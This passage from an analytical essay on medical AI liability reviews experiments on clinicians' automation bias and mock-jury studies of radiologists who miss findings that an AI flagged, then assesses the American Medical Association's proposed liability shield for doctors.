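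The councils make two further, less developed proposals. They think a diagnostic program should count as defective if it performs badly, for instance by missing a tumour it should have found, and they acknowledge that this would significantly extend product liability. They also suggest a "liability sandbox" in which regulators, developers and clinicians would try out different liability rules before adopting them widely. It is unclear how this would work with real injuries, since two patients hurt by the same error could receive different compensation if only one was treated inside the experiment.

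The opinion keeps one feature of the older approach, which is that professionals must always make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. It describes an Italian law of September 2025 that reserves those decisions, and ultimate responsibility for them, to the professional. But under the councils' proposal, the hospital would usually pay the patient, even though the professional has the authority to decide.

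### Freedom to reject advice and its actual effect

A court can ask whether a human could have rejected the advice, or whether the advice settled the outcome. California judges relied on the treating doctors' freedom to refuse when they found that the *Scripps* committee members owed no duty. A maker can answer the first question in advance from the software's contract and design, and asking it reminds doctors that they are supposed to think for themselves. The FDA's fourth condition and Article 14 require more, because the human must also have the means to judge the advice. But a program can satisfy either rule even when its advice settles the outcome for a particular patient.

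The SCHUFA judges asked about the software's actual effect on the decision, which is harder to measure. Suppose a program recommends stopping treatment for 100 patients and doctors agree in 97 cases. If the doctors already favoured stopping in 95 of those 97, the program changed at most two decisions. If they had formed no view, it may have determined all 97. Agreement is 97% either way, so a court would need to know what the doctors thought beforehand or how often they caught the program's mistakes. Hospitals could collect some of this evidence by asking doctors to record a provisional judgment before they see the recommendation.

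Makers could fairly complain that they do not control how hospitals use their products. When a hospital cuts the time for each patient, doctors can end up following a program's advice without the careful review it was designed for. That is a good reason to hold the hospital responsible for the outcome rather than leave the whole burden on the doctor.

Courts already consider a version of the SCHUFA question, whether the advice actually affected the decision, when they test causation in negligence cases. But a court that finds no duty because a human could have refused the advice does not have to reach causation. The *Scripps* members would probably have won whether the court asked about actual effect or the power to refuse, because the doctors they advised had already decided. HeartWise would have had a harder time on actual effect, because nobody at Joshua Sampson's clinic had read his ultrasound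 images.

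## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

Courts seldom learn what a doctor would have decided without an AI adviser. Researchers can test this by giving some doctors wrong advice and comparing them with doctors who receive correct advice or none. In most such experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, though the size of the effect varies greatly. Clinicians also err by rejecting good advice.

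*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors, and left the other half's unaltered.

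*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The chatbot recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. The imaginary program that matched Gabriel Palmer's record to a deadlier disease made much the same mistake.

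Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given correct advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice.

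These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. They cover all six cases, so if only the three altered cases were affected, the drop in those was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial was small, the patients were fictitious, and half of the recommendations were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

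### What the doctors would have done alone

Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect this missing help rather than automation bias.

The distinction matters in a lawsuit because the right comparison depends on the claim. If a patient sues a software maker over an error, the court will ask what would have happened had the output been correct, and the Pakistani trial fits that question well. If the patient claims that the hospital should never have used the program, the right comparison is with a doctor working without it.

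In a 2023 American experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, 457 clinicians in 13 states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

An older pilot study of 50 family doctors, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, measured the effects of both correct and wrong advice on the same people. The doctors diagnosed skin lesions, then saw what they believed was an AI's opinion and could change their answers. The share of correct diagnoses rose by 13 points in everyday cases with correct advice and fell by 24 points in the cases with wrong advice, where the doctors' confidence still rose by about 6 points. Doctors who react this way would be poor safeguards against wrong advice, and they would be unhelpful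 witnesses because they would sincerely remember having been fairly sure.

A recent experiment in pathology found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, so they were hardly accepting its output automatically. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts the rate of automation bias at 38 in 560, or about 7%. That denominator includes assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate was higher when experts who had judged correctly received wrong advice.

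### When the results seem to confirm the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop following a bad adviser once they see how their patients fare. Its two online experiments included a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, chose whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Meaningless labels, supposedly assigned by an AI, described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity.

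In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 as about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both.

The doctors' own choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, so the labels would look accurate because the doctors had acted on them. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group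 and 47 for the other.

Predictions of death could create the same illusion. If a program predicts that a patient has no chance of survival and doctors therefore stop the respirator, the patient's death makes the prediction appear correct. A hospital that checked the program only against outcomes could keep trusting it for years.

Vinas and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from their results. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and may have assumed that somebody had already validated the AI. Medical training also encourages doctors to follow established classifications, so deferring may have been reasonable at the start, though it is harder to defend after 60 patients. No group received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that doctors deferred because the advice came from an AI.

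### Experience, time pressure and explanations

The best-known figures on experience come from a 2023 study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposedly new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Like the Pakistani trial, the study compared wrong advice with correct advice, and real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

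Later work on chatbots also gives little reason to rely on junior staff to catch errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, the model that Qazi and colleagues used. About one in eight found none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher, which undermines the hope that people will check more carefully in such cases.

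In the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure abandoned correct judgments about as often as those without it, but their errors were larger. (The researchers had too little usable data for a formal statistical test.) *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier experiments with non-experts. In both, hurried people seemed to stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to move away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

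Advice can be worth giving even when clinicians must decide quickly. Mastrianni and her co-authors gave 35 doctors and other providers 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and limited time to decide on blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers chose correctly more often with an AI's information and recommendations than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. A summary of the patient's information without a recommendation, which many designers hope will prevent over-reliance, did not significantly improve their decisions. The difference between the two displays was also not significant, so the result is weak evidence for choosing recommendations over summaries.

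Explanations have mostly done little to improve accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the biased model had used, but this recovered little of the lost accuracy. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones did not help significantly more than giving no explanation. Experienced doctors might do better, but these results count against the three bioethics councils' view that an explanation makes it fair to blame a doctor for missing the program's error. They also suggest that a program can meet the FDA's condition on independent review while giving doctors reasons that mislead them.

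### Training, warnings and judging first

In the Pakistani trial, doctors remained vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of AI training, and few hospitals are likely to offer that much. Every participant took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, nobody can tell how much it helped. For the same reason, the trial doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference to automation bias.

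In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples with an AI's help. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. Warning students about the risk of error made them adopt less of the AI's bias. Both figures describe the same accuracy, so a maker's choice to advertise only the success rate could affect how well doctors check the AI's advice. However, the participants averaged 18 years old, and no patients were at risk.

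The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. Many hospital systems could have the same problem, for instance if a doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but must type a justification to reject it. A hospital could instead require a reason for both, or for neither. Participants with favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer errors in that experiment, although Vinas and colleagues found no such effect among doctors.

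The most popular proposal is to make clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the advice. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But the family doctors who assessed skin lesions had judged first and still gave up many correct answers. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI that grew steadily less reliable. Committing to a judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

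A likely reason is that judging first makes people more stubborn in general. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of design reduced acceptance of AI recommendations whether they were right or wrong. If so, doctors who judge first may also resist good advice, which could cancel out the benefit of resisting bad advice.

A chatbot's second opinion may not be independent either, because it may repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it has already seen them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 70 US doctors, almost all of them specialists in internal medicine, to get the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Bihorac reports average scores of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a further analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's three diagnoses all matched the doctor's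 in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it went first.

Bihorac therefore suggests that hospitals test a product by giving the doctor and the AI the same case, recording their assessments separately, and then observing what happens when the assessments differ. Keeping separate records in daily use would also help a court, even if it did not improve accuracy.

### Doctors who reject correct advice

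Rejecting good advice is sometimes a larger problem than following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets; neither group consisted of clinicians. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. Such comparisons depend partly on how often the advice is right, because when it is usually right, people have few chances to follow bad advice and many to reject good advice.

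Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, some of whom could use a chatbot as well as conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the chatbot and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors may have gained little from the chatbot because they dismissed its answers, but they may also have asked it poor questions.

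Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly three-quarters of studies on distrust of algorithms had found such distrust, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. In the mammogram experiment, however, even the most experienced readers were badly misled. Both findings can hold, because the same radiologist may overrule a program on cases that feel familiar and defer to it on ones that don't.

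Cardiologists surveyed by Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) described a more independent approach, saying they treated AI recommendations as advisory and would look for more evidence if they disagreed with one. They wanted to be about 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. The survey measured what doctors believe they do, which may differ from what they do when a confident answer is already on the screen.

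*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied from the chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The trial was not designed to test how doctors would respond to a serious error by the chatbot.

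### Deference to machines, experts and committees

An AI maker could fairly ask whether doctors defer to software more than to each other, and the limited evidence suggests that they may not. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer randomised study in which doctors who teach internal medicine adopted consultation recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

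If that holds up, "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for a more general tendency to rely too much on advice. This helps AI makers less than it might seem, because a program can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it, while a human specialist's bad advice affects only the patients they are asked about. Arizona, at least, also already holds some specialists responsible when they know that another doctor will rely on them.

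Moral advice is harder to study because nobody has a list of correct answers, so researchers can measure only whether the advice changes people's judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read an argument from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgments shifted toward the argument they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had produced it. Yet most said they would have judged the same way without the advice. This is a reason to be cautious when decision-makers say that advice made no difference, as the sentencing judge in *Loomis* said of the score.

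The same three researchers followed this up in *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025). Participants followed advice about as readily without reasons as with them, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. These experiments can't show whether families and doctors deciding about life support would be more tempted to take it than volunteers answering a puzzle online, or would think much harder because the patient is real.

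No published experiment appears to compare how readily doctors defer to an AI and to an ethics committee, and the difference could be large. Committee members are colleagues, so a doctor may feel social pressure to agree with them. There is no comparable pressure from a program unless an employer adds it, as UnitedHealth allegedly did. But committee members can also explain their doubts, and a doctor can argue with them.

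### A tool that prevents 95 errors and causes 20

A tool can help patients overall and still raise a liability question, as an invented example shows. Suppose clinicians working alone are right in 80% of 1,000 cases. With an AI adviser that is right in 950 of those cases and wrong in 50, they are right in 87.5% overall. They are right in 90% of the cases where the AI is right, but in only 40% of those where it is wrong.

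| | Cases | Errors without the AI | Errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 950 | 190 | 95 |
| AI is wrong | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 125 |

The tool prevents 95 errors and causes 20, so a hospital has a strong reason to use it. But the 20 errors happen to patients whom the clinicians would have diagnosed correctly without the tool. The benefit to other patients doesn't compensate them or rebut their claim that the advice caused their injury.

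Thirty patients suffered an error after wrong advice, and ten of them would have suffered one anyway. Nobody can identify the other 20, so for any one of the 30, the chance that the advice made the difference is 20 in 30, or two in three. American civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so all 30 might be able to prove causation if the court accepts statistics of this kind. If automation bias had been weaker and the advice had raised errors only from 10 to 18, the chance would be 8 in 18, and all 18 patients might fail to prove causation even though the advice had harmed eight of them.

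Defendants would dispute the figure of ten errors without advice, because it assumes that the 50 cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for clinicians than the rest. If they are unusual cases that clinicians also do badly on, clinicians alone might have made 20 errors, and the advice would have added only ten.

Even if causation is proved, each defendant can dispute fault. The doctor can point out that clinicians made the same mistake in 30 of the 50 cases, which suggests that a competent professional could easily make it. The hospital can point to 75 fewer errors overall. The maker can say that its program was right 95% of the time and left the decision to the doctor, although the experiments make it hard for any maker to claim that it could not have foreseen the doctor's deference. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the American Federation of State Medical Boards that the physician is "ultimately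 responsible for the use of AI". Under that policy, doctors would be accountable for all 20 additional errors, including those that most of their colleagues would have made.

Better safeguards would reduce the number of such patients, but they can also cause new errors. Suppose the hospital makes its clinicians so sceptical that wrong advice no longer misleads them, which prevents all 20 additional errors. If the same scepticism lowers their accuracy in the other 950 cases from 90% to 87%, it adds about 28 errors. The hospital would then harm more patients than before, and some of them could sue because their doctor had rejected correct advice.

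## Mock juries and the doctors' request for a liability shield

When a doctor rejects correct advice from an AI program and the patient is harmed, the program's output can become evidence against the doctor. Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors blame a doctor more for missing something a program had found than for missing it with no program involved. American doctors are asking legislators for protection in a different situation, when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it properly.

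### The radiologist who missed a brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment on this question in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. The participants were 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They considered two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

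The participants acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The abnormality was always there and the radiologist always missed it, so only the information about AI varied. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions, which had these results for the brain bleed:

- **No mention of AI.** Just over 56% sided with the patient.
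- **The AI missed the bleed too.** 50% sided with the patient.
- **The AI missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate**, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. About a third sided with the patient.
- **The AI flagged the bleed.** 72.9% sided with the patient.
- **The AI flagged it, and participants learned its false discovery rate**, the share of its alarms that are false. They judged the radiologist less harshly than participants who saw the alarm without this figure.

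In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed.

For the brain bleed, a dissenting AI therefore hurt the radiologist's case by more than 15 percentage points compared with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake helped by about six points, a difference small enough to be chance. When a radiologist is wrong, an AI's disagreement seems to hurt the defense much more than its agreement helps.

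Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is "magic" and never errs, and that learning its error rates corrects this. That explains the last version well, since an alarm means less if many alarms are false, but it fits the third version poorly. Jurors who thought the AI was perfect should have excused a radiologist who agreed with it, and learning that it makes mistakes should have weakened the excuse. Instead, they became more lenient. A low false omission rate might have persuaded them that the bleed was unusually hard to see, because a program that rarely misses anything had missed it.

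A defence lawyer should therefore try to get the program's error rate into evidence, but this may be difficult. The maker may have measured the rate on different patients, and what matters is the rate at the radiologist's own hospital. If the hospital never measured it, its doctors would lack their best rebuttal.

### Looking twice

In 2026 the same group tested whether radiologists would be blamed less if they reviewed the scan twice. As in the first experiment, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist concluded that there was none. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after one review, and 53% after two. The 75% is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, which makes a fluke less likely. The 53% is near the figure for a radiologist who had no AI, although that figure comes from a different study.

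The second look did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. It presumably mattered to jurors because it showed that the radiologist had taken the question seriously. Their response is reasonable, since jurors are supposed to judge how carefully a doctor acted as well as how things turned out, but it also rewards a routine that a hospital could add for appearances. Double reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons hospitals buy such programs. A hospital that saved time by limiting its radiologists to one quick look would increase their legal risk.

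Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) presents the result as continuing earlier work, in which radiologists fared better when they agreed with the AI. In that light, a second reading reduces the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI but does not remove it, since about half the jurors still found fault.

An older experiment looked at treatment instead of missed diagnoses. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who received an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, choosing the standard dose instead gave the doctor no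 similar advantage.

That second result is surprising, because courts that rely on customary practice should favour the doctor who gave the usual treatment. Laypeople apparently gave the doctor some credit for following the AI even when it departed from custom. Tobia and his co-authors saw this as modestly good news for doctors who use AI. Bernstein's results are less encouraging but compatible, since in both studies a doctor who goes against the program loses some protection.

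### The doctor's bind

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which doctors bear responsibility whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. This slightly overstates the law, because a doctor is liable only for falling short of the standard of care, and a competent doctor can do either. But it seems about right as a description of the risk. Half the mock jurors held the radiologist liable for a miss that the AI also made, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had been correct.

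The two risks are unequal, so a doctor who thought only about lawsuits could have reason to defer to a program even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a program flags bleeds on 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and it is right about ten of them. A radiologist who overrules all 100 flags misses ten bleeds, and each of those patients has a strong case. A radiologist who defers to all 100 sends 90 healthy people for further tests. Those tests cost money, cause worry and occasionally do harm, but few of the 90 will sue.

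It might be better for patients too, because a missed bleed is more likely to kill than an extra scan. But the doctor's legal risk stays much the same when the balance of medical harms changes. If the next step were brain surgery instead of another scan, 90 unnecessary operations would be far worse than ten delayed ones, and the doctor's judgment would matter a lot.

No mock jury appears to have considered the withdrawal of life support, but the same reasoning suggests that the pressure on doctors would depend on the program's prediction. If it gave a patient a fair chance of recovery and the doctor stopped the respirator anyway, the prediction would be strong evidence against the doctor. If it gave the patient almost no chance and the doctor continued treatment, few people would have a reason to sue, though a family that wanted treatment to end might. A hopeful prediction could therefore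 constrain a doctor almost as much as a New York committee's veto, while a pessimistic one would be closer to ordinary advice.

The radiologist's AI is still advisory, because nobody forbids the radiologist to disagree with it. But a court that releases a software maker from liability because the doctor could have rejected its output is relying on a freedom that may lose the doctor the next lawsuit if they use it. Heitman reported the same worry about ethics committees, and the mock jury results give a rough estimate of its size for software.

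How much a doctor risks by rejecting the advice also depends on circumstances, so "optional" seems to me too blunt a word for a court to rely on. A radiologist who has time to look again, a record of their reasons and the program's error rate can reject its advice at moderate risk. One who reads a hundred scans in a shift, with a flag stored permanently beside each, is formally just as free to reject the advice but would find it much harder in practice.

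Some doctors may respond by avoiding the program. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians saw uses for it in caring for patients and helping colleagues, but said that uncertainty about their liability would lead them to avoid its recommendations. This makes some sense given Bernstein's figures, because a doctor who doesn't consult the program cannot have a correct recommendation from it used against them. But the patient loses whatever the program would have caught, and avoiding it would no longer protect the doctor if using such programs became part of the standard of care.

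### What a mock jury leaves out

These percentages don't predict real verdicts, because more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved, whereas doctors win most malpractice cases that reach an American jury. The differences between the versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, but they also come from people judging short written cases with nobody's money or career at stake.

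A real jury would hear from experts on both sides. The central question in a missed-bleed trial is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and an expert who showed why the scan was ambiguous might reduce the AI's influence on jurors. An expert for the patient could increase it by showing them the scan with the program's outline around the bleed, which would make the bleed hard to miss. The judge would also instruct jurors on the standard of care, and they would have to deliberate, which might either correct or spread the idea that AI is infallible.

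Most disputes never reach a jury. Patients drop claims, judges dismiss them and insurers settle them, and no vignette study measures how an AI's output affects these outcomes. The output could matter more at these stages than at trial. An insurer deciding whether to settle has to guess what a jury would do, so if insurers believe that jurors punish doctors for overruling AI, settlements could rise even if real juries do not punish them.

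The experiments also tested a narrow set of mistakes. Bernstein's radiologists all missed something, and none followed a false alarm into a harmful operation, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would treat a doctor who did. Answers given in 2025 also may not hold for long, because public familiarity with AI is changing quickly. In the Penn State release, Bernstein describes perceptions as evolving along with the technology.

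### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, has argued that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, not automatically on physicians (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). It set out this idea in a framework on October 29, 2026. The framework gives doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities, on the ground that doctors don't control much of how AI is built and installed (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

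*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A developer with enough bargaining power could use such a clause to pass the cost of its own program's mistakes to a clinic, which is the reverse of what Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate.

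Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy that goes further. By Bettelheim's account, it asks for federal and state legislation with these effects:

| Party | What the AMA proposes |
|---|---|
| Doctors | Protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended |
| Developers | A legal duty to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose the product's limitations and performance data |
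| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product |

The AMA's example is a program that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check which information the program used. In such cases the AMA wants the patient to have a claim against the manufacturer, and possibly the health system that required the program, instead of a malpractice claim against the doctor.

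The argument about required tools is the strongest part of the doctors' case. A doctor who must use a program did not choose it, and the organisation that did could have tested it or bought another. But it is hard to decide what counts as a requirement. Targets like those UnitedHealth allegedly set for its care coordinators could have the same effect as one. A hospital could avoid the AMA's rule by "recommending" a program and then scheduling appointments so tightly that nobody could work without it.

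State doctors' groups have made tougher proposals about insurers. The Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution for its August meeting, calls for legislation making commercial health plans that use AI to dictate medical necessity "share equal legal and medical malpractice liability" with their software vendors for any resulting harm. The patient would at least have a defendant with money. But liability would be split equally no matter who made the mistake, so a vendor could fairly object if its estimate was accurate and the insurer misused it.

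### Who else has a view, and whose interests are at stake

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how these systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid post-sale monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither position directly addresses the AMA's liability proposal, but they show where resistance to it would come from, since each group would prefer that someone else do the monitoring.

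Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and answer for them. He said that in most states the provider is liable for now, but he saw a sign of change in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance. One company's policy is thin evidence of a trend, but it suggests that an insurer will sell the coverage the AMA wants developers to carry.

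The AMA has an obvious interest in who is liable, because its members are the people patients sue. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The association had called for limits on doctors' liability for AI well before the new framework. In June 2026 its delegates also adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA's positions would keep the final decision with the doctor but shift much of the liability to others.

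That position is convenient for doctors, but it is coherent. A doctor can have authority over a patient's treatment without any control over how a company trained its model. Holding physicians solely liable has its own problems. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that, as he described them to Law360, would do this for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who doesn't represent a doctors' group, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and he also pointed to developers.

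### The shield compared with committee immunity

Lawmakers and courts have previously protected doctors who act on advice. The *Quinlan* order and the Texas statute both free a doctor from liability once a committee agrees and the other steps are complete. The AMA's shield would also let a doctor rely on someone else's judgment. The Texas process takes weeks and requires a committee to consider the particular patient, but the AMA's main condition is that the doctor used the product as intended, which a doctor might satisfy in seconds, many times a day.

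In another respect the shield is kinder to patients than the *Quinlan* order, which protected every participant and so would have left a family with nobody to sue. The AMA wants to redirect the claim to the manufacturer or the health system, which helps only if the patient can win there. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim over Joshua Sampson's heart scan largely because interpreting scans was the doctors' job. If a shield had also covered the doctors, his widow might have lost both claims. Compulsory insurance wouldn't fix this, because a liability insurer pays only when the company it insures is liable. A legislature that shielded doctors without changing the law on developers would create the gap that the AMA says it wants to close.

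How much the shield would protect doctors depends on what "as intended" means. Many programs stay outside FDA regulation because their makers intend doctors to review the basis for each recommendation. A doctor who accepts such a program's output without reading the reasons is arguably not using it as intended and would lose the protection, so doctors would have a reason to check. But makers write the instructions, and a maker that told doctors to verify everything independently could make the shield almost worthless to them. If "as intended" means only using the program for the right kind of patient, a doctor who accepted an obvious error would still be protected.

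The shield also does nothing for the radiologist whom Bernstein's jurors punished most. That radiologist rejected correct advice, so the product injured nobody. As Bettelheim describes it, the AMA's policy would protect a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who rejects correct advice. This would widen the existing gap between them, which in the brain bleed figures is roughly 50% for the doctor who follows wrong advice and 73% for the one who rejects correct advice. If the shield ended claims against doctors for following wrong advice, following the program would carry almost no legal risk, and overruling it would carry as much as before.

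A liability shield would probably weaken doctors' incentive to check the AI's advice, though it is hard to say by how much. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, including their licences and their consciences. Mansi and colleagues also cite research that finds no clear evidence that legal pressure improves care, and automation bias limits what checking achieves. However, 88% of the physicians in the AMA's survey worried about losing skills, and a statute cannot restore a doctor's lost ability to check a program.

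Moving liability to makers could compensate for less watchful clinicians by giving makers a reason to improve their programs. In the invented example from the previous section, an AI adviser was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, clinicians caught 20 of those mistakes, and there were 125 errors in all. If a shield made clinicians less watchful and they caught only ten, errors would rise to 135. To get back to 125, the maker would have to reduce its wrong recommendations from 50 to about 35, assuming clinicians still caught one in five and did as well as before when the advice was right. The maker might manage that if it faced real lawsuits, and each correction would help every hospital using the program. It would have less reason to try if it could still argue that the doctor made the final decision.

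A better shield would protect doctors who considered the advice carefully, whether they followed or rejected it. It could require a short record of the doctor's own view and, like the three European bioethics councils' proposal, exclude gross negligence. Doctors would dislike the extra record-keeping, and some would fill in the record without thinking. Still, this shield would remove the legal reward for agreeing with the program, which the AMA's version would increase.

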